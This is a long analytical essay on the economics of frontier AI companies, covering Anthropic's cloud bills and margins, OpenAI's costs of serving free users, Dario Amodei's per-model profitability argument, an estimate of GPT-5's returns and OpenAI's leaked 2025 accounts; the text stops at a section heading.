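*This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, published by Zitron in October 2025, lists what Anthropic had paid Amazon's cloud business each month since January 2024. Zitron attributed the figures to people with direct knowledge of the billing and said they were after discounts and credits. He estimated monthly revenue by dividing press reports of Anthropic's annualized run rate by twelve, and filled a gap in April 2025 with an assumed growth rate.

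| Period | Paid to Amazon ($ million) | Estimated revenue ($ million) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,359 | up to 600 | at least 226% |
| January 2025 | 188.5 | up to 83 | at least 227% |
| June 2025 | 321.4 | 333 | 97% |
| September 2025 | 518.9 | 583 | 89% |
| January to September 2025 | 2,660 | 2,550 | 104% |

Zitron concluded that Anthropic could become profitable only by raising its prices very sharply, perhaps doubling them, and he thought customers would refuse to pay that much.

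The bills don't prove that Anthropic lost money on its customers, because they combine the costs of training and serving models. Zitron himself suggested that the $65 million jump between April and May came partly from the final training of the Claude 4 models, which would have cost the same with half as many customers. But the bills also leave out Google, Anthropic's other large cloud supplier. Zitron didn't know how much Anthropic paid Google, so he used several assumptions to estimate a total of $3.3 billion to $5.3 billion for the nine months.

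His table also contains evidence against his conclusion. Between January and September 2025, the monthly Amazon bill rose by $330 million, while estimated monthly revenue rose by about $500 million. Each extra dollar of revenue came with about 66 cents of extra spending at Amazon, including training. With Google's bill added, the total may have been near or above a dollar.

Most of this can now be checked against the prospectus, which, according to Sacra, gives revenue of $2.545 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Zitron's revenue estimate was almost exactly right. Computing and infrastructure expense was $4.381 billion, well above the Amazon bill and within his range. Anthropic therefore spent $1.72 on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue, a worse ratio than in his headline figure.

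His forecast was much less accurate. In the first nine months of 2026, revenue was $33.242 billion and the same expense was $18.808 billion, or 57 cents per dollar of revenue. Each dollar of revenue added since the year before came with only 47 cents of added computing expense, even though Anthropic had lowered its prices. Since the 57 cents include training, serving must have cost less than that. So on average, Anthropic's customers paid more in those months than the computing they used cost. The same can't be concluded for 2025, because total computing expense exceeded revenue and the published figures don't separate serving from training.

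The improvement hasn't been steady. Computing took 48 cents of each dollar in the second quarter of 2026 and 58 cents in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic blaming the increase on the high price of capacity rented at short notice.

### Free users and advertising

In 2025, OpenAI spent nearly as much on serving free users as on serving paying ones. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report by The Information that paying users accounted for about $4.5 billion of more than $8 billion in inference costs, which leaves about $4 billion for free users. Revenue that year was $13.1 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. OpenAI therefore had about 66 percent of its revenue left after covering inference for paying users, but only about a third after covering it for all users.

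PitchBook's *An eye on OpenAI* (2026) gives a lower estimate of $2.9 billion for serving 910 million nonpaying users, or about $3.20 each per year. If that is right, paying users accounted for more of the same total cost than The Information reported, and the margin on them was closer to 58 percent.

Companies and analysts disagree about whether free use is a cost of the product or a form of marketing. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes a free tier "that drives broad adoption", which sounds like marketing, but the company's bookkeeping has been less clear. Sevilla and colleagues point out that The Information reported $300 million of sales and marketing for 2024 but $2 billion for just the first half of 2025, and they suspect that only the second figure includes computing for free users. According to *OpenAI, adding it up*, by capefearadvisors, OpenAI's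 audited accounts for 2025 record $6.05 billion of its payments to Microsoft as cost of revenue and only $527 million as sales and marketing. The marketing entry is far too small to include a $4 billion bill for free use, so most free use probably counts as a product cost in those accounts.

Treating the cost of free use as marketing is reasonable if free use wins enough subscribers. PitchBook reports that 41 percent of subscribers leave within a year, so OpenAI, with 50 million subscribers, needs about 20 million new ones a year to keep that number steady. If the free tier brings in all of them, its $4 billion cost comes to about $195 per new subscriber. At that rate of departure, subscribers stay for an average of about 2.4 years. Someone who pays $20 a month for that long pays about $585 in total, of which about $390 is left after the cost of serving them. On these rough assumptions, free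 use earns back about twice what it costs. The return would be lower for people on cheaper plans and zero for those who would have subscribed anyway.

Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from people who never subscribe. The company began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). That would cover a quarter of what free users cost in 2025. It covers less of the current cost, because OpenAI expected its inference bill to reach $14.1 billion in 2026, according to Sacra. If free users still account for nearly half of that bill, ads cover about 15 percent of their share. The ad business was only six months old, but its annual revenue rate was well short of the $2 billion at the bottom of Sevilla and colleagues' range.

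### Why cheaper tokens need not mean cheaper customers

A lower cost per token doesn't reduce the cost of a task if the task uses correspondingly more tokens. Reasoning models use more tokens than older models did, and agents use even more because they work in a loop, often for dozens of steps. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value, not price* (2026) concludes that customers can tell almost nothing about the price of an agent's task from the price per token.

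Because an agent rereads the record of its work at each step, long tasks are disproportionately expensive. If an agent takes *n* steps and each adds *k* tokens to the record, the total number of tokens it reads is:

*k* × *n* × (*n* + 1) ÷ 2

With 2,000 new tokens per step, a task of 50 steps produces a record of 100,000 tokens, but the agent reads 2.55 million in total. A task of 100 steps requires 10.1 million, about four times as many. Caching lowers the cost, since most of the input is text the agent has already read, which is billed at a tenth of the price. At the prices for Claude Opus 4.7 given earlier, the input costs about $1.73 for the shorter task and $5.95 for the longer one. If the price per token then fell by half, the longer task would still cost 72 percent more than the shorter one did before the cut. Failures also raise the cost, since an agent that fails a third of the time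 and starts again after each failure needs one and a half attempts on average.

kamilkrauspe (2026), in *The Subsidy Era*, compiled rough figures for typical sessions in early 2026. A single chat question used about 1,000 tokens, half an hour or more of interactive coding used 100,000 to a million, and an agent working alone for several hours used about 10 million. The compilation puts the last of these at $100, which is probably too high for work that makes good use of the cache. At the average of 99 cents per million tokens that SemiAnalysis paid, it would cost about $10. That is still half of a $20 subscription for one task.

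OpenAI's 2025 results reflect both savings per token and growth in use. Its inference bill quadrupled while revenue slightly more than tripled, and its adjusted gross margin fell from 40 to 33 percent, according to The Decoder. Longer tasks may be one reason, but OpenAI also had to buy expensive capacity at short notice. Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* that the company's compute margin, which covers only paying users, still rose that year. For paying customers as a whole, then, the savings per token exceeded the growth in use.

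Under a flat fee, every additional token a customer uses reduces the seller's profit. With metered access, the customer pays for the extra tokens, so longer tasks increase the seller's revenue, as an analyst explains in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

### Resellers

Companies such as Cursor and Replit sell coding tools built on other companies' models. They pay a metered price for the models and, until mid-2025, charged their own customers largely flat fees. This puts them in a worse position than Anthropic. If a programmer on a $20 plan uses tokens worth $60 at API prices, a reseller that pays the full API price loses $40. If Anthropic sells the same plan directly and its API margin is 75 percent, the tokens cost it $15 and it makes $5. Anthropic has competed with Cursor in this way since launching Claude Code.

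Zitron's leak also covered Cursor's Amazon bills, which totaled $70 million for January to September 2025. The monthly bill doubled from $6.2 million in May to $12.7 million in June. Zitron blamed new Anthropic service tiers that charged more for guaranteed priority, though he acknowledged that he was inferring this from the timing. Cursor's fast growth and the recent release of new Claude models could also explain the increase.

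The bills reveal little about Cursor's margin, because Cursor bought most of its model access directly from Anthropic and others. The June payment was about 30 percent of Cursor's monthly revenue of roughly $42 million. Zitron cites stronger, though secondhand, evidence from the newsletter Newcomer, in which an investor said that Cursor was spending all its revenue on Anthropic. If so, Cursor's investors were paying for everything else, and some of Anthropic's revenue depended on their continuing to do so. Anthropic has since become less dependent on any one buyer, and no customer accounted for more than 10 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

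Resellers have responded by charging their customers according to use. In June 2025 Cursor replaced an allowance of 500 fast responses on its $20 plan with a guarantee of at least $20 worth of model use, and one customer complained of spending $71 in a day. In the same week, Replit began charging according to the effort each task required. That September, Cursor also began billing by the token for a previously free mode in which it chooses the model. Resellers can also buy fewer tokens from Anthropic. Cursor, for example, built its own model, Composer 2.5, on one that Moonshot AI had released for download, according to Sacra.

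### The shift to metered billing

The model developers have also moved toward usage-based pricing, as GitHub did with Copilot. By May 2026, Willison observed that enterprise customers were paying API prices. Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan starts at $20 per seat a month for access alone, and customers pay API rates for all use. In the first nine months of 2026, consumption-based revenue was $26.3 billion, or 79 percent of Anthropic's total, so losses on heavy subscribers can directly affect at most about a fifth of its revenue. Flat fees remain a bigger concern at OpenAI, which has more consumer subscribers and free users.

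Charging by use protects the seller's margin from heavy use but not from falling prices. Anthropic estimated that new model prices and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That is 3.5 percent of third-quarter revenue, which still rose by $5.4 billion because use grew. The effect will probably be larger in the fourth quarter, because some of the cuts came only in September.

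Charging by usage also moves the risk of an unexpectedly large bill to the customer. Futurism cites an Axios report that an unnamed firm ran up half a billion dollars in Claude charges in one month. Bills like that give companies a reason to economise that flat-fee subscribers don't have. They can set spending caps, send simple tasks to a smaller model or change supplier. Tom's Hardware reports that some firms are already turning to Chinese and open-source models to make their budgets last longer.

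## Profit over the life of one model

To make a profit, an AI company has to earn enough from serving customers to cover the cost of developing the models they use. Dario Amodei argues that each model earns back its development cost, and that the losses come only from paying for a bigger successor. If he is right, the losses should end once development spending stops growing so quickly. A reconstruction of GPT-5's finances suggests that OpenAI's losses in 2025 had a different cause, though Anthropic's results for 2026 fit Amodei's argument fairly well.

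### Amodei's example

Amodei gave his example on the Big Technology Podcast (2025), when the host, Alex Kantrowitz, asked how long Anthropic would take to become profitable. He repeated it a week later on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. An imaginary company trains a model in 2023, sells it in 2024, and meanwhile trains a successor that costs ten times as much:

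| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of the next model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The company's accounts get worse every year, even though each model it has sold brought in twice what it cost. Amodei suggested treating each model as a separate company. Anthropic would then be like an investor who founds a much larger company every year and pays for it before it has any sales.

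Amodei told Kantrowitz that the numbers were not even close to Anthropic's own. When Collison suggested that real models paid for themselves in nine to twelve months, Amodei declined to "make any specific claims" and said only that the business looked very viable model by model.

The tenfold steps match a forecast he made earlier in an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, where he expected models in 2025 to cost several billion dollars, perhaps even $10 billion. Anthropic's actual spending grew more slowly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on all its research and training computing that year.

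Revenue can keep up only if customers value a better model very highly. Amodei told Collison that a pharmaceutical company will often pay about ten times as much for a model that works like a smart doctoral student as for one that works like a smart undergraduate.

The example leaves out the cost of serving the model. Amodei acknowledged this on Cheeky Pint and asked listeners to assume that the model would still make a profit. That is a big assumption, because at a gross margin of 40 percent, which Anthropic projected for 2025, revenue of $200 million leaves $80 million, and the first model never earns back the $100 million it cost to train.

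In February 2026 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a version that includes the cost of serving the model. A model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to serve, and it earns $4 billion, so it makes $2 billion over its life. In the year it earns that $4 billion, the company also spends $10 billion on the successor, so the company loses $7 billion that year.

### When slower growth ends the losses

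Suppose that a model costs *C* to develop and returns *m* × *C* after the cost of serving it, while its successor costs *g* × *C*. In the period when the company sells one and develops the other:

result = *m* × *C* − *g* × *C* = (*m* − *g*) × *C*

In Amodei's original example, *m* is 2 and *g* is 10, so the first result is −8 × $100 million, a loss of $800 million. For the next model, *C* is $1 billion and the loss is $8 billion. While *m* and *g* stay the same, the loss grows tenfold with each generation. In the version he gave Patel, *m* is 3.

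It helps to split the result in two:

(*m* − *g*) × *C* = (*m* − 1) × *C* − (*g* − 1) × *C*

Here (*m* − 1) × *C* is the model's profit over its whole life, and (*g* − 1) × *C* is the increase in development spending from one model to the next. With a first model that costs $100 million, the amounts in millions of dollars are:

| *m* | *g* | Model's lifetime profit | Increase in development spending | Company's result |
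|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| 2 | 3 | 100 | 200 | −100 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 10 | −20 | 900 | −920 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | −20 | 50 | −70 |
| 0.8 | 1 | −20 | 0 | −20 |

When *m* is 2, the company becomes profitable as soon as each model costs less than twice as much as the one before. When *m* is 0.8, it still loses money after development spending stops growing. To make a profit, it would have to spend at least a fifth less on each new model than on the last, and it would probably lose customers to rivals that didn't. In the first year of rapid growth, the two companies look nearly the same from outside, with losses of $800 million and $920 million.

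The value of *m* depends on the gross margin as well as on sales:

*m* = gross margin × revenue ÷ development cost

A model that brings in twice its development cost in revenue needs a gross margin of 50 percent to break even. At a margin of 30 percent, revenue would have to be 3.3 times the development cost.

Dubach (2025) points out in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* that the example works only if every model keeps returning about twice its cost and customers keep paying enough for improvements that cost ten times more. Past success is limited evidence for this, because the amount at stake rises each time. If the first two models return double their cost and a third, costing $10 billion, returns only 80 percent of its cost, it loses $2 billion, nearly twice the $1.1 billion that the first two made.

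Actual development spending grows much more slowly than in the example. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the annual growth of total computing spending, which includes serving, at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. According to Sevilla and colleagues, OpenAI's spending on research computing grew by a factor of 2.3 between 2024 and 2025.

OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research in 2025, and growth of 2.3 times implies that it spent about $6.5 billion in 2024. If its models had returned twice their cost (*m* = 2), the formula would give (2 − 2.3) × $6.5 billion, a loss of about $2 billion. OpenAI's operating loss was $20.9 billion. Costs such as marketing account for part of the difference, but *m* must also have been well below 2.

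### GPT-5's four months

Sevilla and colleagues of Epoch AI estimated whether GPT-5 repaid its development. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue or costs by model, so they counted everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its flagship, including ChatGPT subscriptions and access to older models such as GPT-4o. The period runs from GPT-5's release on August 7, 2025, to GPT-5.2's release on December 11.

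OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. Assuming exponential growth in between, the study arrives at an average of nearly $1.5 billion a month and about $6.1 billion in total. It estimates the costs as follows:

| Cost | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for paying and free users | $4.3 billion | The year's $8.8 billion inference bill, split in proportion to revenue, plus $0.2 billion for servers and networking |
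| Staff | $1.2 billion | 40 percent of pay and stock awards for about 3,500 employees |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion | The 2024 figure, scaled up with revenue |
| Legal, offices and administration | $0.2 billion | The 2024 figure, multiplied by 1.6 to 2 |

Subtracting only the cost of computing leaves a gross profit of nearly $2 billion, or about 30 percent of revenue. After all four costs, OpenAI roughly broke even, not counting research spending.

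A Monte Carlo analysis of these figures repeats the calculation many times, each time picking the uncertain inputs at random from a plausible range. The 90 percent interval for the gross margin runs from 25 to 45 percent. For the operating margin before research, the median is −5 percent and the interval runs from −30 to 10 percent. That interval is wide partly because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of its staff costs belong to serving. The study uses 40 percent, the share of computing that went to inference, but notes that staff may not have followed the same split.

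These figures come from the March 6, 2026 revision, which incorporated new information and comments from people familiar with the matter, received after the first version appeared in January. The revision raised the estimate of inference costs, which lowered the gross margin, and removed the computing for free users from sales and marketing, which improved the operating margin.

The study also leaves out the roughly 20 percent of revenue that OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft under a 2019 agreement. Accounting rules would normally count this as a cost of revenue. The study treats it as a division of profits between the two companies, which makes sense for judging whether AI models in general can be profitable. Counting the payment of about $1.2 billion as a cost would have reduced OpenAI's own gross margin to about 10 percent.

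The study estimates that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research in 2025: $8.3 billion on computing, $4.6 billion on staff, $1 billion on data, and $1 billion on offices and other technology. It assumes that work on GPT-5 began after the release of its predecessor, o3, on April 16, and estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research between then and August 7.

They get that figure by assigning 35 percent of the year's research spending to the period. That share looks slightly too high, because the period makes up 31 percent of the year and ends before the most expensive months. At the growth rate they assume, the share would be about 29 percent, or $4.3 billion, which is still more than twice GPT-5's gross profit.

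On the study's own numbers, *m* is $2 billion ÷ $5 billion, or 0.4. Research spending that grows 2.3 times a year rises by about a third every four months, so *g* is about 1.3, and the result for the period is:

(0.4 − 1.3) × $5 billion = −$4.5 billion

Of that loss, $3 billion arises because GPT-5 didn't earn back its development cost, and $1.5 billion comes from the larger budget for its successors. OpenAI would have lost most of the money even if it had frozen its research budget, whereas under Amodei's argument, the whole loss would come from the growth of that budget.

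Even a gross margin of 45 percent, the top of the interval, would have produced only $2.7 billion in gross profit. OpenAI would have needed a margin above 80 percent to recover $5 billion in four months. The result depends more on how much research spending one attributes to GPT-5 and how many months of its revenue one counts.

### Which research belongs to which model

Most research spending never goes into a model that customers can use. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research computing spending that three companies put into final training runs, which produce the released models. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending on research computing from stock-market filings and estimated the cost of the final runs from the models' published details. The share was 22.6 percent at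 MiniMax, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024. The companies spent the rest on experiments, training data generation and unreleased models.

The choice of which costs to include can therefore turn GPT-5 from a heavy loss into a huge success:

| Cost charged to GPT-5 | Amount | *m*, with gross profit of $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run only | about $0.3 billion | about 7 |
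| Four months of research, a year earlier | about $2.2 billion | 0.9 |
| Research from April to August 2025 | about $5 billion | 0.4 |

The figure for the final run assumes that it used the same share of research computing as OpenAI's final runs did in 2024. A manager who has already paid for the experiments should use this figure when deciding whether to do the final run, because the money spent on experiments can't be recovered.

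A figure that leaves out failed experiments is the wrong one for judging whether OpenAI can cover its costs. Nobody knows in advance which experiments will fail, so revenue from the successful models has to cover the failures too. On Cheeky Pint, Amodei compared this to drug development, where revenue from a few successful drugs has to cover many failures. But in his example he mentions only what it costs to "train a model", and it is unclear whether that includes the experiments.

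Research shared between models is harder to assign. Sevilla and colleagues note that earlier reasoning models such as o1 probably contributed to GPT-5, and that some of the work from the summer of 2025 will benefit later models. They chose a simple cutoff. Its advantage is that each dollar of research counts toward exactly one model if the next model's period starts where the last one ends.

The cutoff may be too late. Spending was growing so fast that earlier research cost much less. If the work behind GPT-5 took place a year earlier on average than the study assumes, it cost about $2.2 billion, and the model nearly earned that back. But the more expensive research of 2025 would then count as a cost of later models, which would have to earn that much more. The allocation doesn't change OpenAI's total loss, only how much of it is attributed to GPT-5 and how much to expansion.

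### How long a model earns

GPT-5 made about $500 million of gross profit a month. At that rate it would have taken ten months to repay $5 billion, but it was OpenAI's flagship for only four. Sevilla and colleagues attribute its short time as flagship to competition, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. They compare frontier models to infrastructure that loses its value very quickly.

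However, a model continues to earn revenue after its successor appears. FutureSearch found that OpenAI's overall margin on computing rose because customers shifted toward cheaper older models and enterprise contracts, while the economics of its newest models did not improve. If older models are that valuable, four months is too short a period for calculating a model's lifetime profit.

The study partly allows for this, because it credits GPT-5 with everything that GPT-4o and other older models earned during the four months. If it added GPT-5's later sales, the study would have to remove the older models' sales. OpenAI's revenue was roughly tripling each year, so GPT-5's later sales were probably larger, and the method probably understates GPT-5's revenue somewhat. Most customers who signed up for GPT-5 also kept paying after December 11, and the study counts those later payments toward GPT-5.2.

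Sevilla and colleagues also extended the period to include GPT-5.2's first three months, when OpenAI made about $2 billion in gross profit. This brought the total for the two models and the intermediate GPT-5.1 to about $4 billion. Assuming that GPT-5.2 took at least two more months of research, they put the combined development cost at over $7 billion. These figures raise *m* from 0.4 to just under 0.6. They thought that three more months of sales might be enough to break even. At February's rate of $700 million a month, it would have taken more than four months, and OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol by June.

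Competitors who cheaply imitate a model can further shorten the time it makes money. Dubach's main objection to Amodei is that a company can't earn back $10 billion if a freely downloadable model is about as good six months later. Denain and Wu make the related point that if most of the research budget goes to finding out what works, a competitor who learns this from the leader can get the same result for much less. They cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models.

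When Kantrowitz raised open models, Amodei called them a "red herring". He said he cares only whether a rival's model is better, and that somebody still has to pay to run a downloadable one. The second point is true but does little to address development costs, because a company that hosts someone else's model doesn't have to recover them.

Companies that learn from the leaders still have to pay for research. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

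### Whether research spending can stop

On the Big Technology Podcast, Amodei said that a company that stopped investing in its next model would probably have a viable business with its existing ones. Dwarkesh Patel objected that such a company would profit for about two months and then lose its margin, because it would no longer have the best model. Epoch AI supports this objection, arguing that frontier models have such a small lead over models that run on a personal computer that a company whose models stopped improving would struggle to keep a market advantage.

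Amodei largely conceded the point to Patel, saying that a company that stopped training new models would fall behind and lose its customers. Research is therefore a permanent cost for any company that wants to stay at the frontier. This doesn't refute his argument, because the formula already includes the cost of a successor in every period. But no company can plan on bringing *g* anywhere near zero, and each model has to return at least the cost of the next one.

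He claims that development spending will eventually level off. Computing is growing about threefold a year, while he expects an economy transformed by AI to grow by perhaps 10 to 20 percent a year, so the growth of computing has to slow at some point. Each model would then cost about as much as the one before. A company with an *m* of 1.2 would make a profit equal to a fifth of its development cost with each generation, but one with GPT-5's 0.4 would still lose 60 cents of every dollar it spent on development.

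On Cheeky Pint, Amodei described two ways the growth could end. Companies might keep scaling up until models can't get any larger, which would leave them with big and very profitable businesses. Or models might stop improving sooner, and a company would lose what it had spent on its last model and return to its previous size. With his figures for 2025, that one-time loss would be $10 billion at a company with revenue of $2 billion.

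He gave Patel a simple model of the stable state. A company spends $100 billion a year on computing and divides it equally between research and serving. The $50 billion for serving supports revenue of $150 billion, so the company makes a profit of $50 billion. In general, ignoring staff and other costs:

profit = computing bill × (gross margin − research share) ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A company makes money when its gross margin is higher than the share of computing it uses for research. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic met this condition in 2025. OpenAI used about half its computing for research, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and had a gross margin of about 33 percent. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion of its estimated $6.8 billion in computing costs on research, or 60 percent, and had a gross margin of about 40 percent. The formula gives Anthropic a loss of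 $2.3 billion before staff costs.

Patel doubted that the research share would stay at half. If progress is as valuable as Amodei says, he argued, a company should put more than half its computing into research and make no profit. Amodei replied that the returns diminish. Raising the share from 50 to 70 percent gives researchers only 1.4 times as much computing, which makes the next model slightly better, and the extra $20 billion might do more good if spent on serving customers or hiring engineers.

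This reasoning is weaker when competing models are close in quality, because a slightly better model can attract many customers. Amodei expects the industry to resemble cloud computing, where three or four large companies compete but keep reasonable margins because few others can afford to enter. Patel answered that AI already had three leading companies and none of them was making a profit.

Sevilla and colleagues are relaxed about losses on individual models, because investors routinely accept losses from fast-growing companies. They mention Uber, which accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion before its first profitable year in 2023. The comparison is imperfect because Uber didn't have to replace its main product every few months at a higher cost. Sevilla and colleagues also note that a model that loses money can still attract customers and investors for the next one.

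### Evidence from 2026

OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's Chip Users explorer. If its newer models earn back as small a share of their cost as GPT-5 did, this spending would increase both parts of the loss.

Anthropic's overall results allow a rough test of *m*. Rijo reports that the company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, so revenue from its existing models covered the development of its next ones and all its other running costs. In the formula, this means *m* was higher than *g*. Research spending was almost certainly still rising, which puts *g* above 1, so *m* must have been above 1 as well.

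In the third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue growth also slowed. Over the two quarters, the company still made $407 million, which is close to breaking even.

Anthropic's computing spending grows about fourfold a year, which means it doubles about every six months. If research spending grew at the same pace and a model earns for about six months, *g* was about 2, and a company that breaks even must also have an *m* of about 2, the same number as in Amodei's original example. The estimate depends on both assumptions, and with a shorter model life or slower research growth, *m* would be closer to 1.

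Amodei's explanation of how profits arise gives some reason for caution about the second quarter. A company has to order data centers a year or two before it uses them, so it must guess how much customers will buy. If demand is higher than expected, the company serves customers with chips it had intended for research, and profit rises. If demand is lower, researchers get the spare chips and the company makes a loss. He told Patel that a company that committed to $1 trillion a year of computing and earned only $800 billion would go bankrupt.

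On this account, an unexpectedly profitable quarter can mean that a company has less computing power for its next model than it wanted. Anthropic bought computing power at short notice in the third quarter, which suggests that it had bought too little earlier.

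## OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI is privately held and publishes no accounts, so outsiders long had to estimate its finances from run rates and leaked figures. On June 15, 2026, Zitron published the main figures from the company's audited statements for 2024 and 2025 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times had independently verified the figures, which show 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of about $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

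Much of the disagreement about the statement arises because Zitron published a total for each line but not the notes that define what the line includes. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, was wary of leaked numbers and expected OpenAI to release final figures within months as part of a stock market listing. OpenAI now plans to list in 2027, so the leak is still the fullest account of its finances.

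### The income statement line by line

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Charged by Microsoft in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 3.5 times | |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 2.8 times | 6.05 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 2.5 times | 10.59 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 5.2 times | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 1.7 times | 0.04 |
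| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | 2.4 times | |

Cost of revenue, the direct cost of delivering the product, fell from 72 to 57 cents per dollar of revenue. Research spending fell from $2.11 to $1.47 per dollar of revenue but still made up more than half of all costs. Research spending was also about $4 billion higher than Sevilla and colleagues had estimated, which makes it even less likely that GPT-5 earned back its development cost.

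Sales and marketing was the only expense that grew faster than revenue. The $5.73 billion total probably isn't all advertising, although Prof G Media treats it that way and compares it with the price of Super Bowl slots. Press reports put OpenAI's marketing at only $300 million in 2024, against $1.11 billion in the audited statement, so the audited figure must include something other than campaigns and promotions. This may be staff pay and stock awards, the cost of serving free users, or both.

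Half of OpenAI's costs, $17.2 billion, were charges from Microsoft, which is also one of its largest shareholders. Capefearadvisors calculated that Microsoft's charges made up 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue and 55 percent of its research costs. At the end of the year, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $3.64 billion, about two and a half months of charges.

Two of OpenAI's large investors also paid it as customers. Microsoft paid $303 million during the year and SoftBank paid $867 million, together about 9 percent of revenue. Such payments can make a company look more popular than it is, but the effect here is small. Without them, OpenAI's 2025 revenue would still have been more than three times its 2024 total.

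### Why there are two net losses

News reports give OpenAI's net loss for 2025 as either $38.5 billion or $60.4 billion. Both figures come from the same statement:

| Step | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | −20.92 |
| Fair-value charge on convertible interests and warrants | −41.55 |
| Interest and other items, net | +2.12 |
| Net loss of the whole group | −60.35 |
| Part assigned to noncontrolling members' capital | 17.87 |
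| Part assigned to redeemable noncontrolling interests | 3.95 |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | −38.53 |

The figure for interest and other items is what remains when the published lines are subtracted from each other.

The largest item is the non-cash fair-value charge. Before OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, its investors held rights that could convert into shares, and those rights became more valuable as OpenAI's valuation rose. The company doesn't expect the charge to recur, according to a Financial Times source quoted in Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due*.

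When a company controls a subsidiary that other people partly own, its accounts include the subsidiary's entire loss and then assign those owners their share. The whole group lost $60.4 billion, of which $38.5 billion was OpenAI's own share. Zitron wrote that OpenAI had lowered its loss by "removing" $21.8 billion of costs, and that the meaning of the two entries was unclear. The entries have standard labels, and the lower figure doesn't mean that the business spent less.

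The same Financial Times source gave a third figure, saying that OpenAI lost only $8 billion excluding a charge of roughly $30 billion. Prof G Media found this impossible to reconcile with an operating loss of $21 billion and concluded that somebody was either confused or lying. Most likely, the source took OpenAI's own part of the loss, $38.5 billion, and subtracted OpenAI's part of the charge, roughly $30 billion, which leaves about $8 billion. A reader of Prof G Media suggested instead that the $8 billion measures cash flow, which is also possible.

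If the subtraction is right, the $8 billion excludes the other owners' entire share of the loss. Removing the full charge from the group's loss leaves $18.8 billion, which is close to the operating loss. The operating loss is the best of these figures for judging whether OpenAI's business covers its costs.

### What the statement shows about customers

Garrison Lovely argues in Obsolete that the statement refutes Zitron's central claim. Revenue exceeded cost of revenue by $5.57 billion, so OpenAI makes money on its typical customer, and enough growth could eventually pay for research.

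OpenAI's accounts clearly contradict the strongest version of the claim. On a podcast in November 2025, Zitron said that OpenAI's inference alone cost "two or three times what they are making in revenue". For the full year, that would be $26 billion to $39 billion. Even the lower amount would leave less than $8 billion of OpenAI's total spending for all research, marketing, staff and offices, and Microsoft's research charge alone was larger than that.

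Lovely overstates his case by treating the data as definitive proof that ChatGPT earns much more than OpenAI spends on running it. The statement combines ChatGPT with the API, so profit on one could offset losses on the other. It also gives only an average, which doesn't show what heavy use on one plan costs OpenAI. He adds that investors who see the full books wouldn't fund a company with negative unit economics, but investors have often funded growth at companies that sold below cost.

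According to Lovely, Zitron replies that training costs belong in gross margin. Adding all research spending to cost of revenue gives a margin of −183 percent for 2024 and −104 percent for 2025. But the two costs have different causes. Between the two years, cost of revenue rose by 52 cents and research spending by $1.21 for each extra dollar of revenue. OpenAI needed the extra cost of revenue to serve new customers, while its managers chose the extra research spending and would have faced much the same decision with fewer customers.

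One of Lovely's readers made the better objection that he ignores the cost of winning customers. OpenAI's cost of revenue and marketing spending totaled $3.76 billion in 2024 and $13.23 billion in 2025, slightly more than its revenue in both years. Each extra dollar of revenue in 2025 came with $1.01 of these costs, so that year's growth left nothing to pay for research.

This comparison is somewhat harsh, because marketing in one year brings in subscribers who keep paying in the next. But projections based on Lovely's 43 percent margin still need to include the cost of acquiring customers. For OpenAI to become profitable by growing, its marketing spending has to grow more slowly than revenue, and in 2025 it grew much faster.

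### Where OpenAI books the cost of free users

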